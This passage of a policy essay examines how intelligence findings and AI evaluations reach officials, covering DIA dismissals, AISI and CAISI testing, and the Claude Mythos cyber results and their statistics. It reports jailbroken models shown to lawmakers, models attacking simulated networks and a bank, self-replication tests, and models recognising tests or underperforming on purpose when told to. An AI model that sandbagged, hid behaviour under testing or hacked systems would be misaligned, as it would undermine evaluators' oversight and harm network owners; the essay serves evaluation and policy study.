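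These objections had some merit. The DIA had written its report within days of the strikes, before anyone could inspect the underground halls. The estimates may also have measured different things, since Iran might need years to rebuild a destroyed plant but only months to enrich uranium at another site with surviving centrifuges. But low confidence in "a few months" meant that the agencies did not yet know the answer, so it did not show that "obliterated" was correct.

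Hegseth removed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, in August. The press reported only a "loss of confidence" as the reason. Critics in Congress linked the dismissal to the Iran report and accused the administration of treating intelligence as a test of loyalty. Hegseth dismissed two other senior officers on the same day and had already removed many more, so the report may not have been the only reason or even the main one.

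The DIA's report could not have influenced the June strikes, because analysts wrote it afterwards. It might have affected later choices, such as whether to negotiate or strike again. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following February, but no public evidence shows whether the DIA's judgment influenced that decision.

### The dismissals of 2026

In 2026 the removals spread from a few leaders to whole offices. Bill Pulte, who was briefly acting director of national intelligence, started with layoffs at the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines the agencies' work on terrorism. In late July he announced a fifth and "near final" round of terminations. Griffin notes, however, that the New York Times doubted how far the cuts had gone.

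The administration had two main reasons for shrinking ODNI. When Gabbard announced her reorganization in 2025, she said that the office had become bloated and that the reorganization would save more than $700 million a year. She also accused some of its units of partisanship. People who worry about the cuts can still accept the argument about bloat and cost, because ODNI adds a layer of review and coordination to work that other agencies already do.

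The second argument has a longer history. Griffin quotes Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, who complained in 1995 that analysts' claim to special authority could hide "ignorance of facts, policy bias, or any number of things". Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the NIC, replied to the more recent suspicions in June 2026. He wrote that he had known the politics of only the few staff members closest to him, and that his staff worried constantly about politicizing their work.

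Even an administration that distrusts the council can find its authority useful. In July 2026 officials released documents and cited the council to support the claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The Associated Press examined the documents and concluded that they showed the opposite. Citing the council fits Rovner's explanation of why leaders want more than silence from their agencies. At his confirmation hearing the same month, Jay Clayton, the incoming director, would not tell senators who had won the 2020 election. Griffin doubts that employees who heard this would feel encouraged to report unwelcome facts.

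Fear of dismissal would hurt the president too. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign government is behind an attack, and his analysts are right 80 percent of the time. If they say yes, he should be 80 percent sure. Now suppose he is known to want that answer, and fear leads half the analysts who would have said no to say yes. Analysts then say yes in 90 percent of the cases where the government is guilty and 60 percent of those where it is innocent, so a "yes" should leave him only 60 percent sure. He hears the answer he wanted more often but learns less from it, even when the analyst who gives it is sincere.

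Nobody has measured how many analysts have changed or withheld a judgment since the removals. The council seems to have still been producing unwelcome conclusions months after Gabbard dismissed its leaders. Its paper on Iran, which leaked in March 2026, said that even a large assault would probably not bring down the government. Researchers could learn more by comparing how often agencies recorded dissents before and after May 2025, but most of the assessments containing them will stay classified for decades.

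## Who tests AI systems for governments, and what do officials receive?

Officials who want evidence about a new AI model usually have to ask the company that built it, because British and American government testers see unreleased models only under voluntary agreements. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, collect evidence about foreign governments without asking their permission. Officials also hear about AI models from the companies themselves, private testers, and scientists who review published research.

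| Supplier | Access to models | Who can refuse | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Leading models, often before release | The developers | Public reports; unpublished findings, briefings and exercises for national security officials |
| CAISI (US) | Unreleased models from five developers, often with safeguards reduced or removed; foreign models on public release | The developers, for unreleased models | Internal assessments; few public reports since June 2026 |
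| Developers | Everything they build, including models they never release | The developers choose what to disclose | System cards (public documents describing a model and its test results), private briefings, demonstrations |
| Independent testers such as METR | Public models, plus whatever a developer lets them see | The developers, for unreleased models | Public reports |
| International AI Safety Report | None of its own | Nobody, since it relies on published research | A long public review with a summary for policymakers |

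METR is a nonprofit best known for measuring time horizons. Its work often reaches officials second-hand, for example when AISI uses METR's method to measure the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts run no tests for the report, so a minister who reads the same finding there and in an AISI paper may be seeing the same evidence twice.

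### AISI and its Trends Report

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It can't compel a company to hand over a model. But its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so a finding can reach Downing Street without passing through several layers of editors.

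In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of results from testing more than 30 systems since November 2023. According to the report, the best models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 the best models succeeded over 40 percent of the time. In hacking, models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024, and the length of the hacking tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months.

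Some of the headline figures are easy to misread. In the summary, models score up to 60 percent higher than human experts on open-ended biology questions. This is a relative difference: experts with doctorates scored 38 percent, so a model 60 percent ahead of them scores about 61 percent. Success on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but AISI had no evidence of a model trying this spontaneously.

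AISI didn't set out to compare particular models or developers, and it withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. A minister could learn from the report that hacking ability was growing fast, but not whether to worry about the model a company planned to release next month. The figures also go out of date quickly. By May 2026, *After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino, put the doubling time for AI performance in general at four months. If that rate also applies to hacking, the length of task a model can manage would quadruple in eight months instead of doubling.

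National security officials receive more from the AI Security Institute (AISI) than the public does. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes exercises and briefings that helped them plan for new capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings will "inform policy decisions" but doesn't identify a decision that they changed. These sources are good evidence that AISI's work reaches officials, but very little evidence that it affects their decisions.

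### CAISI

The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025, but its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to assess foreign models and to argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last duty gives CAISI a reason to prefer results that make American models look safe, however scrupulous its testers are.

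CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated both. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but outsiders can't check that figure. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing.

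The companies are free to stop cooperating, and CAISI has no permanent standing in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House finished a wider testing framework in August 2026 but has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to release the results or disclose that the company took part. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether a company did well or refused to take part.

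In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI has since changed its name again, and its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released later in June.

Two former officials quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said in November that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already described a plan to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings, while others expect the testers to gain prominence and perhaps money. Sherman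 Kent and his critics had the same argument about how close intelligence analysts should be to policymakers.

CAISI has less money than AISI. The Associated Press puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about a sixth, because Transformer counts a loan worth roughly $5 million a year on top of the $10 million budget. Transformer also found that, in recent system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only inside the government.

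### What Congress saw of Mythos

On 18 March 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties. They talked mostly about security, including how rivals can copy advanced AI systems, according to *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026). Nine days earlier, Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". The company said the label was punishment for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

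In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI gave staff of a House committee separate classified briefings on their newest models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* describes these as among the first briefings lawmakers had received on the subject. Members who relied on their staff would have received the staff's summary of each company's own account of its models.

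Members themselves attended a different briefing that week, on jailbroken models, which are models manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. They saw how such a model could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles was struck that most of what they saw was available off the shelf. Withholding Mythos would not reduce that danger, so a member who wanted "guardrails" afterward could have meant several policies.

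In mid-May, Anthropic executives showed the members Mythos working live on software vulnerabilities. An aide who attended said the session reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies the most advanced American models so they could fix flaws before attackers used them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. That conclusion is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in selling its models.

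The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, later told Punchbowl News about a closed-door demonstration. As relayed by The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), he said the company had Mythos look for a weakness in a banking system and use it to take money out of accounts. Mythos did so, then found and fixed the same flaw.

General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency (NSA), briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. One of them, Mark Warner, told a hearing on 11 June that Rudd had said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within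 hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Rudd may have overstated the finding, or Warner may have misremembered it, and no text of the briefing is public.

### What a demonstration adds to a score

A member of Congress who hears that models complete half of all apprentice-level hacking tasks may not know what an apprentice could do to a bank. When she watches money leave an account in a live demonstration, she understands the consequence and sees how fast it happens and how little the person typing has to know. She can also interrupt and ask to see something else.

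She can't see how often the model fails. Suppose a strong model succeeds at the bank task in 90 percent of attempts and a weak one in 10 percent, and she thinks the company is equally likely to have either. In 20 attempts, the weak model has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the strong one is practically certain to. If the company makes 20 attempts and shows her a recording of one that worked, the recording should therefore raise her belief that the model is strong only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. A single successful live attempt should raise it to 90 percent, provided the company didn't choose the task because it had already seen the model succeed.

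An official who is shown a model attacking a bank should ask how many times the company has tried the task, whether the bank is a replica, and whether anyone is defending it. With a score based on many attempts, she would have the answer to the first question and could compare the model with last year's. Testers could combine the score with a demonstration by picking one of the scored attempts at random and showing it to her, even if it failed.

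### The company as a source on its own product

A developer knows its model better than anyone else because it has the model first, sees all its own test results and can watch what customers try to do with it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported shutting down several possible efforts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. An outside tester could not have discovered those efforts. Developers also use unreleased models internally, and Rosen and Covino note that the existing agreements seem to cover only models meant for the public.

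Critics suspect Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's dangers. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus recalls that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the company called Mythos too dangerous to release and held quiet meetings in Washington. Two months later, he notes, it was selling a version with guardrails. The sequence doesn't prove that the warning caused the jump. A security expert with an inside view of Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with selected organizations, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, said the model was simply better at coding tasks than earlier ones.

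But the alarm also hurt Anthropic. In June the government ordered it to keep foreigners from using its newest models, and the company complied by disabling them for every customer. It then argued that the government's concern did not justify such a step. A developer can gain from stressing a danger when it wants attention or contracts, and from playing it down when it faces restrictions. Officials therefore can't correct for its bias by assuming that it always exaggerates the danger or always understates it.

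Other companies' evidence has the same problem. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that month about a way his team had found around the safeguards on Fable, a limited version of Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells AI models of its own, so it's hard to say whether it stood to gain or lose from the warning. Jassy took his concerns directly to a cabinet member, much as Alexander Sachs had brought Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in person.

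An outside test can check some of these claims. AISI writes many of its own questions, keeps them private, and runs each task ten times on each model. It can also give the same tasks to competitors' models to see whether a dangerous model is more dangerous than what attackers already have. AISI's evaluation of Mythos showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other governments soon wanted to learn from AISI's work. However, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at exploiting such weaknesses. They wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to play down the difference.

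Outside testers depend on the version of the model that the company gives them. Rosen and Covino warn that models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, which makes it harder to infer how they behave outside tests. AISI found that some models could deliberately perform badly on tests when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. A government can also lose access to a model. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

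Many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, reportedly because of his ties to the company. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

### Tests built around the model or around the decision

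An independent and accurate test may still not help an official make a decision. Pozniak and Sania make this argument about AI systems that diplomats and military planners might use in their work, in a July 2026 workshop paper, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*. They find that researchers often start with a model and a suspected fault, then choose tasks that expose it. They would rather start with a job that a foreign ministry does, then specify what the system should produce, how to score it and where a person takes over.

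To measure the gap, they screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world subjects, such as whether language models escalate simulated crises. The other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization, where the rules are fixed and players don't face the long-term consequences of a real treaty.

One proposed task for testing an AI system is spotting signs that a crisis is escalating. Testers would check whether the system's probabilities are well calibrated, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it preserves the caveats in its sources. They would also compare how well the system does alone, how well analysts do alone, and how well the two do together. An official deciding whether to buy the system could use those results directly.

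The count of 12 may be too low. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the papers their search had excluded and found none that belonged on the list. But even if they picked those papers at random, that result is compatible with the search having wrongly excluded as many as 0.6 percent of the roughly 78,600 papers outside their shortlist, or about 470. The search probably missed far fewer, since a paper on foreign policy would normally use words that it looked for. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments may have classified evaluations.

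Their argument concerns tools for officials, but it can also apply to tests of dangerous abilities. In the Country X case, the energy minister can't decide whether to pay for a night shift just from knowing that a model reached the control computer in three of ten attempts. Testers could run the attack 100 times with nobody watching the network and 100 times with staff on duty. If the model succeeded 30 times without staff and five times with them, she could weigh the difference against the wage bill.

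Some tests should still start with the model rather than with an official's decision, because officials can't ask about an ability nobody has discovered. A test made for one minister's decision is also hard to compare with last year's results or another country's. AISI could measure how fast hacking ability was growing only because it had given similar tasks to successive models, whether or not anyone had a decision to make at the time.

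## What is lost when an AI evaluation is summarised for officials?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within two weeks, AISI had published its test results, and two British ministers and a regulator had cited them in letters urging companies to improve their security. All of these texts are public, so outsiders can compare the results with what officials wrote about them, which is seldom possible with intelligence estimates.

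### The test

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests one skill in isolation, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the takeover.

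Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. No model had finished before. The next best, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The testers had told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI couldn't say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

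Other limits may have made Mythos look weaker than it was. AISI ended each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos was still improving up to that limit. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of what it could do to the equipment.

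### Two letters about one test

The first letter came on 15 April from Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, whose department includes AISI, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), they told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Six days later, Natalie Black, a director at Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (2026), also cited AISI but called Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

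| | AISI's evaluation | Ministers, 15 April | Ofcom, 21 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the advance | "A step up" over earlier models | Strengthened slightly: "substantially more capable" | Weakened, then strengthened: "incrementally more capable", but "a clear escalation" |
| Result | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Dropped | Dropped |
| Test conditions | Access to the network, no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts | Dropped | Dropped |
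| Well-defended systems | Unclear whether Mythos could attack them | Dropped | Dropped |
| Pace | Rapid improvement, with no doubling time | Added: doubling every 4 months, compared with 8 before | Kept, as a "rapidly accelerating trend" with no figure |
| Advice | Basics such as security updates and access controls | Kept | Kept, with official guidance for essential services |

AISI's published evaluation uses neither "substantially" nor "incrementally", but there is a case for each. AISI found "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the multi-step attacks. Black's sentence was about exploiting vulnerabilities, which is closer to what the capture-the-flag tasks measure, while the ministers were writing about cyber offence in general. The results on the simulated network also support both words. Mythos averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6,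 but it finished three times and Opus 4.6 never did.

An operator who received both letters could not have worked this out from them. Black's sentence otherwise follows the ministers' wording closely, so the change of adverb may have been an edit that nobody checked against the evaluation. But her letter linked to the evaluation, where an operator could have found the caveats.

The ministers may have seen unpublished AISI results. If so, "substantially" could be AISI's own word from a private briefing. The April evaluation doesn't contain a doubling time, so that figure must have come from somewhere else.

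People who relied on the letters then had trouble telling who had found what. techUK, a trade association, credited the four-month figure to AISI's "latest report". ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Assess Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026) covered a similar letter from Ofcom to telecoms companies, and described the model's advanced abilities as "claimed by the regulator", although Ofcom was relying on AISI's tests.

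### Four months, 4.7 or eight?

In May AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which measures the best models' time horizon on self-contained hacking tasks at an 80 percent success rate. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

The ministers' "4 months" matches neither figure. Rounding 4.7 would have given five, the number CyberScoop used. The ministers' figure might instead come from METR's data. AISI calculates from those data that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.2 months, or every four months if Mythos is included. Alternatively, AISI may have made a new estimate of its own after testing Mythos.

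If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold, and if every eight months, almost threefold. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That implies a little over fourfold growth in a year.

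The difference between 4 and 4.7 months is about as large as the uncertainty in AISI's estimate. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them.

The ministers changed the meaning of the figure more than its size. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling, which sounds like everything an AI model can do, but AISI had measured one type of hacking task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A doubling in the length of those tasks doesn't make a model twice as dangerous or twice as good at anything else.

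The comparison with "every 8 months previously" is also easy to misread as a sudden change of speed. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, most of which had passed when AISI made its November estimate. AISI also called the change an acceleration, but part of it came from re-estimating those earlier months.

Later results gave more support to what the ministers had said. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend predicted, so the true doubling time may be four months or less. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

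### What ten attempts can show

Even the most careful summary of "3 of 10" has to deal with how few ten attempts are. If Mythos's true success rate on the simulated network is p, chance alone will make the observed rate differ from p. A 95 percent Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

Solving this gives a Wilson interval of about 11 to 60 percent. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives 7 to 65 percent. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval would narrow to 22 to 40 percent.

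After publishing the April results, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 31 to 83 percent. This overlaps the April interval between 31 and 60 percent, and a true rate of 45 percent for both versions could easily have produced both results. Reporting that Mythos had doubled its success rate in a month would therefore overstate the evidence.

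If the two versions were equally good and finished the task nine times in 20 attempts between them, chance alone would split those successes six to three or more unevenly about 37 percent of the time. So these attempts don't establish that the newer version is better at it.

These results don't show that the versions are equal either, since the true rates could be 15 and 80 percent. There is other evidence that the newer version is better. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older version had been unable to complete it.

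The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In a June review of the public evidence on Mythos, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recorded the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Two results of 3 in 10 are consistent with the models being equally reliable, but also with one being several times as reliable as the other.

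Headlines tend to omit even the number of attempts. The Decoder wrote that the newer Mythos was the first model to "clear all" of AISI's simulated attacks. The model had completed both simulations at least once, but it had failed in 11 of 20 attempts.

A Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. AISI could run the attack a thousand times on an undefended network and still not know how often it would succeed against a defended one.

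### DeepSeek, in the report and in the announcement

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

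The technical report was much more guarded. MeriTalk quotes CAISI's disclaimer that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The first disclaimer is too cautious to be useful, because a comparison on 19 benchmarks shows which models did better on them. A policymaker needed something in between, such as "The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, by the widest margin in software engineering and hacking."

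The size of the lead depends heavily on the subject. CAISI later published a table of scores alongside its evaluation of Kimi K2, another Chinese model. The models' scores ranged from 16.7 to 73.5 percent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, so "dominates" is a fair description of that result. They ranged only from 85.5 to 90.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which is too small a difference for that word.

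The announcement's claim about cost is broader than the finding it summarises. In a heading, the announcement claims that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the finding is that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

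MeriTalk then reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35 percent more. If GPT-5 mini costs 65 cents for work that costs a dollar with DeepSeek, DeepSeek costs 54 percent more (1/0.65 = 1.54). This mistake made DeepSeek look better, so errors in a summary don't always serve the interests of whoever commissioned the test.

The announcement stated the test conditions for most of its detailed findings. For example, it says that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It also says that the agents that sent phishing emails and stole passwords did so in a simulated environment. Lutnick's quotation, which a busy reader sees first, left out these caveats. His view that foreign AI is dangerous to rely on was partly a policy judgment, which benchmark scores alone can't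 settle.

### Two headlines from one biology trial

A single study can support two accurate headlines that seem to contradict each other. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work related to making viruses. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without instruction. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off.

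The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The obvious headline, that AI didn't help, would leave out this uncertainty.

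The researchers designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate supports the headline "AI makes novices 40 percent more likely to succeed". The model uses more of the data than the main result does, but it deserves less trust than if the researchers had specified it in advance.

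The two results also differ in scope, since one is about finishing a whole sequence and the other about a single task. A fair summary could be: "The AI models of mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners finish the sequence. They may have helped modestly with individual tasks, but probably did not make success three times as likely." Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them will change. By late 2026, a minister reading the trial will be reading about models more than a year old.

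### When a missing caveat changes the decision

The ministers could reply that the missing details made no difference to their advice. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take the same steps as for traditional cyber threats, and AISI's evaluation recommended much the same. A company with outdated software should update it whether Mythos succeeds in three attempts out of ten or six, and whether hacking ability doubles every four months or every eight. Even if the success rate is 11 percent, the bottom of the interval, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts on an undefended network has about a 69 percent chance of getting through at least once.

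Sceptics of the alarm gave similar advice. The Record reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, but that the steady spread of hacking tools should still prompt organisations to reassess their defences. A shorter letter is also more likely to get a board's attention than one full of token limits and confidence intervals.

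This is a good defence of the letters, but only for cheap precautions that are worth taking anyway. Suppose the energy minister in the Country X case expects one attack on her grid this year, and a successful attack would cost $100 million. Software updates costing $100,000 are worth buying if they reduce the attacker's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. Rebuilding the control network would cost $10 million, so it is worth doing only if it reduces that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

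If she reads only "three in ten", she may think the rebuild would cut the chance from 30 percent to nearly zero, and order it. But if staff watch her grid day and night and already hold the attacker's chance to 5 percent, the rebuild can save at most $5 million, half its cost. The caveat about active defenders would therefore change her decision on the rebuild but not on the updates.

The caveats missing from the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate mattered more than those missing from the British letters, because Congress was about to vote on going to war. In the biology trial, the small sample matters most to an official who wants to relax safeguards because AI "didn't help".

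Some of the British government's plans also depend more on the details than its letters did. On 22 April, Jarvis (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*. Much of what he described was help with basic security, which makes sense at almost any level of threat. But he also said Britain would need national AI-powered defences that could find and fix weaknesses faster than people can. How much to spend on those defences, and how soon, depends on what models can do against well-defended networks, which AISI had not yet tested.

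In the speech, Jarvis said that Mythos had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. He didn't say whose testing had found them, and AISI's evaluation contains no such count. Officials deciding how large a defence program to build would need to know how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

### What one page needs

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example of how to summarise an evaluation. It covers a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The one-page summary opens with the judgment that GLM-5.2 was "probably" ahead of every other open-weight model at its release, and compares it with American models a reader may already know. It calls the safeguard results "mixed" and warns that people who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

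In the rest of the document, CAISI separates its overall judgment, its own results and the developer's claims. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Next to this claim, CAISI reported that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own software tests. A minister who saw only the developer's claim would have thought the Chinese model was closer to the American ones than CAISI found.

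CAISI's summary could still be better. It doesn't give a probability range for "probably", and it omits the margins of error shown in later charts and tables. It also doesn't explain what the results mean for any particular decision.

A good summary also states the test conditions in the same sentence as the result. AISI does this in its May post when it explains a time horizon. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's own set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble the ones AISI tested. The sentence is clumsy, but it makes clear that the estimate applies to those conditions and not to AI capabilities in general.

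The April result on Mythos could have reached ministers in this form:

> Mythos can take over a small company network that nobody is defending, if it already has access. In AISI's simulation it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate is probably between 11 and 60 percent. No earlier model had succeeded. The test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so we don't know how Mythos would do against a well-defended network. With more computing power it might do better. These results are a good reason for all organisations to fix basic weaknesses now, but they don't show whether organisations with strong defences need new ones. AISI plans tests with active defenders that could help answer this.

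That is about 110 words, which leaves most of the page for the trend, the developer's own claims and any disagreement among the experts. The writer should also give the date of the test and the exact version of the model, because by May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos that finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

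## How do forecasts of AI progress enter policy?

British ministers could learn from AISI's tests what Mythos was able to do in April 2026. But a national defence program takes years to build and will face newer models by the time it is ready, so ministers need a forecast to decide how large the program should be.

Officials encounter forecasts of AI progress in several forms. Some extend a measured trend, as Kendall and Jarvis did when they told business leaders that capabilities were doubling every four months. Others come from surveys of when experts expect a milestone, or from platforms such as Metaculus, which combine forecasts from anyone who signs up. Small groups also publish their own timelines. The best known of these groups is the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*.

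These forecasts often rely on METR's chart of time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's measure "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

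### How METR measures a time horizon

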